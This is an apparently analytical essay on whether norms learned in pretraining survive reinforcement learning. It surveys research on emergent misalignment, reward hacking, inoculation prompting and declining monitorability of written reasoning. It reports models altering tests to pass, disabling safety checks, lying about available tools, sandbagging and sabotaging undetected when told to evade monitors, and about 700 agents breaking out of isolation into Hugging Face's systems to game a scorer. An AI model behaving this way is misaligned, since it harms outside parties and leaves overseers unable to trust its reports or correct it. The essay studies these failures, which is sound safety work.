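*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares how much a model can learn from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from each token of text. Ord estimates that it learns about 3 bits per token once it predicts text fairly well. He considers 10,000 tokens a reasonable length for one attempt at a hard reasoning problem. A text of that length supplies about 30,000 bits, while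 a pass-or-fail attempt supplies at most 1. For an AI agent that works through a million tokens before its result is checked, the ratio is 3 million to one.

The totals for a whole model are even further apart. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts as 5.3 million bits. The separate reward for format could at most have doubled this. At 3 bits per token, its 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens come to about 44 trillion bits, roughly eight million times the 5.3 million.

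Thinking Machines, an AI company, tested how many adjustable numbers a network needs to learn such a small amount of information. It used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the network's weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. At the lowest setting, 8,192 numbers describe the addition to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has almost 17 million. The company trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. The attempts provided at most 320,000 bits of information, and the additions contained 3 million adjustable numbers. The model did as well as one in which every weight could change. When the company instead fine-tuned models on large sets of examples, small additions ran out of capacity and learning slowed. The company predicts that LoRA could also reproduce R1-Zero's results.

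In the LoRA runs, none of the pretrained weights changed. But the added weights are used in every calculation, so they could still affect how the model behaves in any situation.

A few bits can also select a very different behaviour, provided the model is already capable of it. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one item from about a million. One bit is enough to determine whether a bilingual model answers in English or French, which changes every word. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post whose author calls it speculative, uses this idea to explain why reinforcement learning works so well despite Ord's figures. Most of the information in pretraining concerns tokens that don't affect whether a task succeeds, while all the information in a reward concerns success. In a large network, a small change in the weights can also cause a large change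 in behaviour. On this account, rewards can perfect a skill that the model almost has, but they carry far too little information to teach it a language from nothing.

Ord accepts part of this. He calls his figures upper bounds and agrees that the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is worth little. He expects the shortage of information to make models narrower, highly skilled at the tasks they practise but improving less at others.

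The information argument offers limited reassurance about norms. A few million bits can't teach a model a whole new morality, but one bit might decide whether it acts on the morality it learned in pretraining. A limit on how much a model can learn from rewards also doesn't limit how much training can damage it. Adding random numbers to a network's weights could ruin it, even though those numbers contain no information. To find out what survives, researchers have to compare models before and after training.

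### Why reinforcement learning forgets less than imitation

A common measure of how far training has moved a model's behaviour is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Imagine someone who knows only the trained model and tries to predict what the original model will do. The KL divergence is the average extra surprise this person gets from using the wrong model. If an outcome had probability p before training and has probability q afterwards, then

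KL = Σ p log₂(p/q),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes.

Take the coding model that sometimes credits the author of borrowed code, and say it does so in 80 percent of its programs. If it still does so in 80 percent after training, the KL divergence is 0. If the habit drifts to 70 percent by chance, the divergence is only 0.04 bits. But if developers fine-tune the model on example programs of which only 10 percent include a credit, and the model comes to match them, the divergence is

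0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.97 bits.

The reward puts no consistent pressure on this habit, but fine-tuning copies whatever the examples do, including things that nobody meant to teach.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found this difference in practice. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, using either reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on examples. The reinforcement learning used a pass-or-fail reward, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. They then tested the model on unrelated benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. Reinforcement learning left these scores almost unchanged, while fine-tuning lowered them for the same gain on the new task, most sharply when that task was mathematics.

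To investigate the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues taught a small network to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further only to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer to a picture of an even one, so the network could solve the task in many ways. The KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96 percent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while the size of the weight changes accounted for at most 58 percent. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71 percent of the variation in forgetting.

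Reinforcement learning usually produces a small divergence because the model learns from its own attempts. Suppose it gives correct answer A in 40 percent of attempts, correct answer B in 10 percent and a wrong answer in the rest. If training keeps only the successes, the model will give A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent, so it still prefers A by four to one. Fine-tuning on someone else's examples of B would reverse that preference. Shenfeld's team proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges on the successful solution closest to the original model. (The proof measures the divergence in the opposite direction from the version that best predicted forgetting, so it doesn't fully explain the experiments.)

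Fine-tuning can preserve even more of the model if someone chooses the right examples. When Shenfeld's team fine-tuned the small network on the set of correct labels closest to its existing outputs, it forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning.

These results give some reason to expect norms to survive when the reward neither favors nor penalizes them, but most of the benchmarks tested knowledge and skill rather than conduct. The Qwen model had also already been post-trained, so the experiment shows that reinforcement learning preserves much of what a model already has, but not how much of that came from pretraining. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know whether the pattern holds in the largest models. R1-Zero's mixing of languages is another reason for caution. If every successful solution breaks a norm, even the one closest to the original model will break it.

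### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of published models before and after training. It reports that reinforcement learning changed only 5 to 30 percent of the parameters, spread across nearly every part of the network. The paper counts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference tuning, as reinforcement learning.

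What the model trained on mattered more than the type of training:

| Model and training | What it learned from | Parameters unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuning | Answers unlike its own | 6.8% |
| Zephyr, DPO | Answers unlike its own | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.1, DPO | Answers close to its own | 81.4% |
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning | Its own attempts | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, fine-tuning | Its own correct answers | 91.2% |

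This fits Shenfeld's explanation, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that rounding can make weights look unchanged when they aren't. Many developers store weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 has no effect. When Shenfeld's team repeated their own training in a more precise format, the model performed just as well and none of the weights stayed unchanged. Reinforcement learning seems to make many very small changes rather than a few large ones.

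The count of changed weights is therefore weak evidence that norms survive. Small changes across a network can add up, and in Shenfeld's experiments networks sometimes forgot a lot after their weights had changed only a little.

### Adding and removing text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested conduct more directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They changed what a model learned in pretraining and checked whether the effect outlasted post-training. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One had ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of terms to filter out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9 percent of the pretraining data. The other two had ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving well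 in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving badly.

The test consisted of 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can either make it faithful to the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations from some of the questions but not others. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training:

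| Pretraining text | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Without discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| With added bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| With added good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, which used about two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of answers. Most of the original gap between the ordinary model and the model trained on examples of good behaviour remained. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned answer in 34 percent of cases, compared with 9 percent for the other model.

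The post-training did little to oppose or reinforce the deception and pursuit of power that the test covered. Its safety examples mainly taught the models to refuse toxic or dangerous requests. The experiment therefore shows what lasts when later training mostly targets other behaviour.

One result suggests that the effects of pretraining don't simply persist. The model trained on examples of bad behaviour was the worst of the four before post-training, but afterwards it did better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that familiarity with bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier to target in post-training. If so, pretraining also leaves the model with an ability to recognise misconduct, which can help later training as well as hinder it.

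The amount of text mattered less than one might expect. In one comparison, a model given good examples throughout pretraining made misaligned choices 13.2 percent of the time after post-training. A model given about a tenth as many, only at the end of pretraining, did so 15.2 percent of the time. Adding the examples lowered average performance on tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

These models were small, and choosing between two written answers is much easier than behaving well through a long task. The post-training also included no reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so we can't tell from the study whether the effect would survive training like R1-Zero's. Developers had other models write the useful text to teach a particular standard of conduct, as Dearnaley recommends. The model trained on ordinary web text, which is closer to what most developers use, did much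 worse.

### When persistence prevents correction

A lasting effect of pretraining is welcome only if developers like what the model learned. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji et al., 2024) describes elasticity, the tendency of a model under further training to move back towards what it learned in pretraining and lose what it learned in alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make it behave well.

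They measured this by compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits a program using the model needs to store it. After a disturbance, the model's compression of a large dataset changed less than its compression of a small one. Pretraining text might run to trillions of tokens and alignment examples to only millions or billions, so a disturbance should change the model's compression of the alignment examples much more.

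Elasticity would help preserve good norms learned in pretraining, but it would also preserve habits of flattery, cheating and power-seeking that the model learned from the same text. A developer could train a bad habit away, then find that it returns after training on something unrelated. In a milder example, post-training and an explicit instruction to behave well together reduced the ordinary model's misaligned choices in Tice's experiment by only 11 points.

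Shenfeld's results seem to show the opposite, because the Qwen model kept its ability to follow instructions, which post-training usually teaches. Both findings can be true if the outcome depends on how much later training changes the model. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts may change it too little to undo recent training, while fine-tuning on unfamiliar examples changes it more. Developers who want a correction to last would then have to be careful about every later stage of training, including stages unrelated to conduct.

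### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, explain how both good and bad habits could survive in the same network. They compare a base model to an author. To predict a story or a forum discussion, the model has to represent the beliefs, aims and manners of many characters, including honest people, swindlers and fictional robots. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier writers and say they are unsure how completely it explains an AI assistant's behaviour.

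On this view, pretraining provides the range of characters and post-training narrows it. This could explain how so few bits of reward change a model so much, since twenty bits are enough to pick one character from a million. It would also explain why Tice's documents worked, because they gave the models better examples of what an AI is like. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had never trained on examples of Pangolin doing so.

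Some of their other evidence is odd behaviour that nobody is likely to have rewarded and that looks borrowed from pretraining text. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, the standard goal of a dangerous AI in thought experiments.

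The rest of the evidence comes from inside the networks. Researchers use tools called sparse autoencoders to break a network's activity into simpler features, such as one for sarcasm. An autoencoder trained on a base model usually still works on the post-trained model, which suggests that the features keep much the same meaning. Other researchers found a pattern of activity that distinguishes the Assistant from less helpful characters, and the same pattern already existed in the base models. Marks and colleagues point out that current tools may be better at finding features left over from pretraining than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

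Behaviour unlike that of any person or fictional character would count against the theory. Possible examples are that language models have claimed 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and that some comply with harmful requests if the user adds a particular string of gibberish. Marks and colleagues attribute these failures to the model as author rather than to the character it writes. A novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C will write a scientist who says so, without meaning the scientist to be a fool. They would be more troubled if the words served a purpose outside the story, such as a coded message in the numbers the scientist mentions.

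That defence is plausible for arithmetic mistakes, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because one can attribute almost any strange behaviour to bad writing. The defence can still be tested, because better authors should make fewer such mistakes, so inhuman behaviour should become rarer as models become more capable. If it became more common, or consistently helped the model achieve something that the Assistant had no reason to want, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

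The theory doesn't clearly predict whether the model's reasoning will stay readable. It should if the network treats the reasoning as the Assistant's own thoughts. But if the network treats it as its own scratch work for producing the Assistant's answer, the theory doesn't rule out the shorthand that Silver and Sutton expect.

Even if the theory is right, whether the model keeps human norms depends on which character it adopts. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues explain this as a change in the kind of character the Assistant seems to be. Tice and colleagues tested whether their improved pretraining would reduce the effect and found that it did not.

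### Larger models and more reinforcement learning

The persona selection model might also no longer apply if reinforcement learning became a much larger part of training. A LessWrong comment on *the persona selection model* raised the possibility that reinforcement learning could eventually use more computation than pretraining. The commenter cited *AI 2027*, a scenario of future AI development in which heavy reinforcement learning distorts the model's existing character instead of selecting another. A distorted character might keep some human norms and lose others in a combination that nobody would predict from human writing.

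According to Ord, developers concentrated on enlarging pretraining from 2018 to 2023, then turned increasingly to reinforcement learning. Post-training took less than a tenth of Olmo 3's computation, but a small share can grow quickly. If reinforcement learning uses 1 percent of a model's training computation, a tenfold increase would raise its share to about 9 percent, and a hundredfold increase would raise it to about half.

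After that, scaling reinforcement learning further becomes very expensive. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates from OpenAI's published results that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as letting it use 100 times as much computation when it answers. In his example, that increase would make training as a whole about 100 times as expensive. He concludes that such increases will soon be impractical. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning, so his ratio may not hold for newer models.

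The share of computation is also a poor guide to how much a model could change. If developers spend a hundred times as much computation on attempts that are a hundred times as long, they get the same number of pass-or-fail results, and so no more information. More detailed rewards, such as partial credit for each stage of a task, would provide more information.

Some evidence suggests that larger models keep more of their pretraining. Ji and colleagues report that elasticity grew with model size and the amount of pretraining text, though they leave measuring the effect of size precisely to later work. Mukherjee and colleagues found that DPO left 81.4 percent of the parameters unchanged in an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model and 95.2 percent in a 70-billion-parameter one. Rounding may explain some of that difference. In another model, the unchanged share fell as reinforcement learning continued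 but levelled off at around 80 percent.

None of these figures measures whether a larger model keeps its norms through more reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues don't know whether the same amount of added text would be enough for a much bigger model, or whether its effect would survive much longer post-training. They have released their models, so other researchers could train all four with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning on mathematics, where the reward has nothing to do with honesty or power, and see whether the differences in behavior disappear.

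## What happens when reward conflicts with human norms

A norm is most at risk when breaking it earns more reward than following it, as with the rule against tampering with tests in the earlier coding example. The pessimistic reading of the bitter lesson predicts that enough training will teach the model to tamper. It doesn't predict how the model's other conduct will change, such as whether a model that cheats at programming will also lie to users. Since 2025, several experiments have found that bad conduct can spread like this, and they offer some evidence on whether the original norms are still in the network.

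In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain why such conflicts are so common. People want many things from a proof or a program, but a reward reduces them all to one number, so very different behaviour can earn the same score. Checking only the final answer, for example, gives full marks to both a valid proof and a fabricated argument that reaches the same answer. The team expects the problem to grow as models become more capable and are trained more heavily, because searching harder for reward turns up more ways to score well without doing what people intended.

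### Six thousand insecure programs

The best-known experiment used imitation rather than reward. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with a program that contained a security flaw, with no warning about it. The team had first reported the resulting misalignment a year earlier in *Emergent Misalignment*.

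On new coding requests, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, as expected. Surprisingly, it also gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time when researchers asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4o never did. Models trained this way said AI should enslave humans, or advised a user who was fed up with their husband to hire a hitman. After the same training, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50 percent of the time, while the rate for weaker models was close to zero. Another language model judged the answers, so the exact rates depend partly on its standards.

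Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure programs when the user had asked for them for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. The insecure code had the effect only when the assistant was secretly sabotaging its user, so Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the examples imply.

They also fine-tuned a base model from Alibaba's Qwen family. It answered every question with code, so they embedded the questions in a web programming task. The base model then gave misaligned answers at a higher rate than its post-trained counterpart, which means the effect doesn't depend on earlier safety training. The exact rate is unreliable because a program that displays "join my cult" could count as either insecure code or a misaligned answer.

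### Rewarding bad advice

Rewards can have the same effect without any bad examples to copy. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train copies of OpenAI's o3-mini, each in one area (health, law, car maintenance or programming), with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Many copies also became misaligned on unrelated questions, especially those that started from a version without safety training.

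Since a reward carries so little information, the OpenAI researchers infer that broad misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Some of the models named a character in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona".

### Erased or redirected norms

These results have two possible explanations. Training may have erased what the model knew about good conduct. Or the model may still have human concepts of good and bad conduct, and training has moved it towards a bad character it learned from text, as the persona selection model would suggest. The two explanations lead to different predictions about what researchers should find inside the network and how much work it should take to restore good behaviour.

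Betley's teaching example already favours redirection, because if flawed code only weakened a network's norms, it should do so regardless of why the user wanted the code.

OpenAI's researchers then analyzed GPT-4o's internal activations with a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model. They found a feature that was most active in pretraining text when morally dubious characters were speaking, and called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned without further training, while weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several other features that controlled misalignment involved sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

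*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. In the most extreme case, strengthening one feature of Google's Gemma 3 produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning on bad advice. The researchers then searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the harmful features. The top matches included many stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking political commentary.

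Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model had written from the same pages did. The rate of misalignment reached 10.4 percent for Gemma 3, compared with 4.0 percent when the questions and answers were based on random pages. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character from pretraining to the role of the assistant. The link between that character and particular text is less certain. The developers of these models haven't published their pretraining data, so the web pages came from a different collection, and a page that activates a feature didn't necessarily help to create it.

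Further evidence suggests that pretraining shapes the result. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a pretrained model's internal activity as it read the test questions. From this they could partly predict how well aligned its answers would be after narrow fine-tuning.

These comparisons could miss features that form during training, as could the autoencoder evidence for the persona selection model. Vetter's team also found that fine-tuning weakened features related to refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity, as well as strengthening bad characters. But when they amplified a feature for polite uncertainty in a misaligned Gemma 2 model, misaligned answers fell from 27.5 to 1.25 percent. If amplifying one feature is enough to restore good behaviour, training can't have erased much of what that behaviour requires.

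The strongest evidence comes from retraining. The OpenAI team took the GPT-4o model that had trained on 6,000 insecure programs and fine-tuned it on about 120 secure ones. Only 0.1 percent of its answers were then misaligned. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the figure to 0.5 percent. Secure programs contain nothing about murder or slavery, so the model can't have learned from them that these are wrong and must have kept that knowledge from before.

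Recovery was less complete on a wider set of tests, where some kinds of bad behaviour hadn't returned to their original level after 180 training steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining restored the broad norms easily, but the habit of writing insecure code, which the earlier training had directly taught, was harder to remove.

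### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Reward hacking is a more realistic source of misalignment than deliberately rewarding a model for bad advice, because it can happen while developers are trying to train a good programmer. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models by reinforcement learning in a setting like the one the company uses for its products. Models that learned to cheat on their tasks also became misaligned in other situations.

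*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports two further findings from the Anthropic study. Later training on human preferences left a model misaligned in some contexts and well behaved in others. Inoculation prompting, which means saying in the training prompts that cheating is allowed, worked better and made misalignment spread much less.

In a smaller experiment of this kind, the OpenAI team trained one version of o3-mini on programming problems with a weak grader that didn't detect when the model altered the tests. By the end of training, it cheated about 80 percent of the time. Another version, trained on the same kinds of problem with a stricter grader, almost never cheated.

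Neither version gave any misaligned answers on the team's main test. But the cheating model was more likely to confidently answer questions that required tools it didn't have, and to disable safety checks that got in the way of its task. Cheating therefore spread to other behavior, though less dramatically than bad advice did, and a developer who ran only the main test would have missed it.

A reward for passing tests explains why the model cheated on tests, but not why it lied about tools. It may have adopted a dishonest character like those in fiction. Or, as Wang, Tian and colleagues propose, it may have learned a general strategy of satisfying whoever is grading it, whether or not it does the task. A confident answer about tools would serve that strategy even if the model had not adopted a dishonest character.

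Inoculation prompting is some evidence for the first explanation. The model still cheats and earns the reward, so it has just as much chance to learn the strategy, but the cheating no longer breaks a rule. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan et al., 2025) reports a similar result with imitation. Models were trained on three narrow sets of bad examples, each with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". They still learned the narrow behaviour, but showed almost no broad misalignment when tested without that instruction.

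Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) sketches a simpler explanation mathematically. Suppose training pushes a model's rate of cheating up to 80 percent. Training has to raise the rate by 80 points if the model never cheated before, but by only 10 if a prompt that permits cheating already makes it cheat 70 percent of the time. If half of that 10-point change carries over to prompts without the permission, the rate there rises by 5 points. Useful skills learned under the instruction may also carry over less well. This explanation doesn't depend on the model having a dishonest character, but the model must already be able to recognize cheating and do it on request.

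### Misconduct that depends on context

Dubiński and colleagues found that several of these remedies partly hide the problem. They asked the usual questions, then repeated them in a form that resembled the training data, for example by requesting the answer as a string of Python code. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Model and training | Usual questions | Questions resembling the training data |
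|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code mixed with 10% helpful conversation | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 helpful conversations | near 0 | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | near 0 | 7.1% |

The last row also qualifies Betley's original result, because a legitimate reason for the insecure code didn't fully protect GPT-4.1. It did protect GPT-4o, whose figure was only 0.3 percent. Inoculated models weren't fully protected either. After training on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under instructions as innocent as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI".

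Reinforcement learning may leave less of this hidden misconduct, because the model learns from its own attempts. To imitate that, Dubiński's team trained GPT-4.1 on its own false answers to trivia questions, along with an instruction to answer falsely. Under the same instruction, 11.6 percent of its answers to the usual questions were then misaligned, compared with 21.6 percent when it had trained on another model's false answers. The advantage didn't hold for every model they tested.

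These results are hard to reconcile with erasure. A model that answers almost every ordinary question well still has its norms, even if a request for Python code makes it ignore them. But the results also weaken the claim that misalignment is easy to reverse, because OpenAI's researchers didn't test for cues of this kind after retraining on 120 programs. Even after training on 10,000 helpful conversations, about one answer in 240 was misaligned when the cue was present. Of the four senses of persistence, the best supported is that the model still represents the norm. It is much less certain that good behaviour extends to every situation.

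### Whether written reasoning stays readable

A reward for correct answers encourages a model neither to write obscurely nor to explain itself honestly. Its written reasoning can become hard to read, as R1-Zero's did when it mixed languages, or stay readable but stop reflecting how the model reached its answer.

In 2025 the reasoning of misbehaving models was often revealing, as the "bad boy persona" shows. Gizmodo reports that in mid-2025 several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

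By September 2026 OpenAI had evidence that misconduct was harder to detect by reading GPT-6 Astra's reasoning than by reading that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes this as a fall in monitorability. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a more detailed company document that calls the decrease "substantial".

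Astra includes less incriminating information in its reasoning and has more control over what it writes there. Forkast reports control scores of 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9 percent for Astra and describes the rise as an improvement, but it is a drawback for anyone who relies on the reasoning to catch misconduct. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text, so Astra's reasoning seems to have lost more candor than readability.

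Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide, so they show that it can hide, not that it usually does. Astra did better than its predecessor on other norms, receiving about half as many flags for serious misconduct in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if the system that raised the flags relied partly on written reasoning, it may have missed more of Astra's misconduct than of its predecessor's.

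It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed to the decline. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a new architecture, recurrent depth, in which part of the reasoning never appears in words. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said that the first press report on the architecture had caused undue alarm, and that the company had limited its use of the technique. Silver and Sutton predicted that learning systems would find a better medium for thought than human language, but in Astra's case engineers supplied some of that medium.

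To separate the causes, researchers would have to train networks with and without recurrent depth using the same reinforcement learning, and measure monitorability at several stages. Developers could also reward legibility directly, but some parts of it are much easier to reward than others. DeepSeek kept its model's reasoning in one language by rewarding the share of words in that language. Candour is harder to reward because it would require a grader that could identify what the model had left out.

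### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a test of their computer security skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI allowed an outside investigation. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

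According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that the apparent motive was to understand how the test's scorer worked. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

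This looks like a clear case of agents pursuing a score at other people's expense. It is tempting to conclude that reinforcement learning had destroyed the norms they learned from text, but at least three histories could have led to the same behaviour:

- The norm was lost. An earlier version of the model would have recognised the break-in as wrong and refused, but further training removed that knowledge.
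- The norm was overridden. The agents could still recognise the break-in as wrong, but the pursuit of a score outweighed this.
- The norm was never acquired. Human writing has plenty to say about burglary, but much less about what an AI agent owes to outsiders when its task is to attack software.

At least one agent refused to take part and described the activity as malicious, so the norm can't have vanished completely. The other agents may have treated the break-in as part of the exercise, since the test called for attacks, much as an inoculated model treats cheating as permitted.

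The number of agents doesn't help much either. The 700 participants read one another's messages, so their decisions were not independent, and a few early messages could have influenced many of them. Their records are also an imperfect guide to their reasons. According to noze, 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

To tell the three histories apart, researchers would need to test the base model and several later versions in the same situation many times, with no other agents influencing them. They would also need to ask each version whether the conduct was acceptable, and measure how much retraining it took to stop the conduct. If the base model couldn't recognise the problem, it never had the norm. If the base model could but the final version couldn't, training removed the norm. If the final version could still explain why the break-in was wrong and a little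 retraining stopped the conduct, the norm had been there all along. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to establish whether such behaviour comes from particular runs of reinforcement learning, and that it expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.
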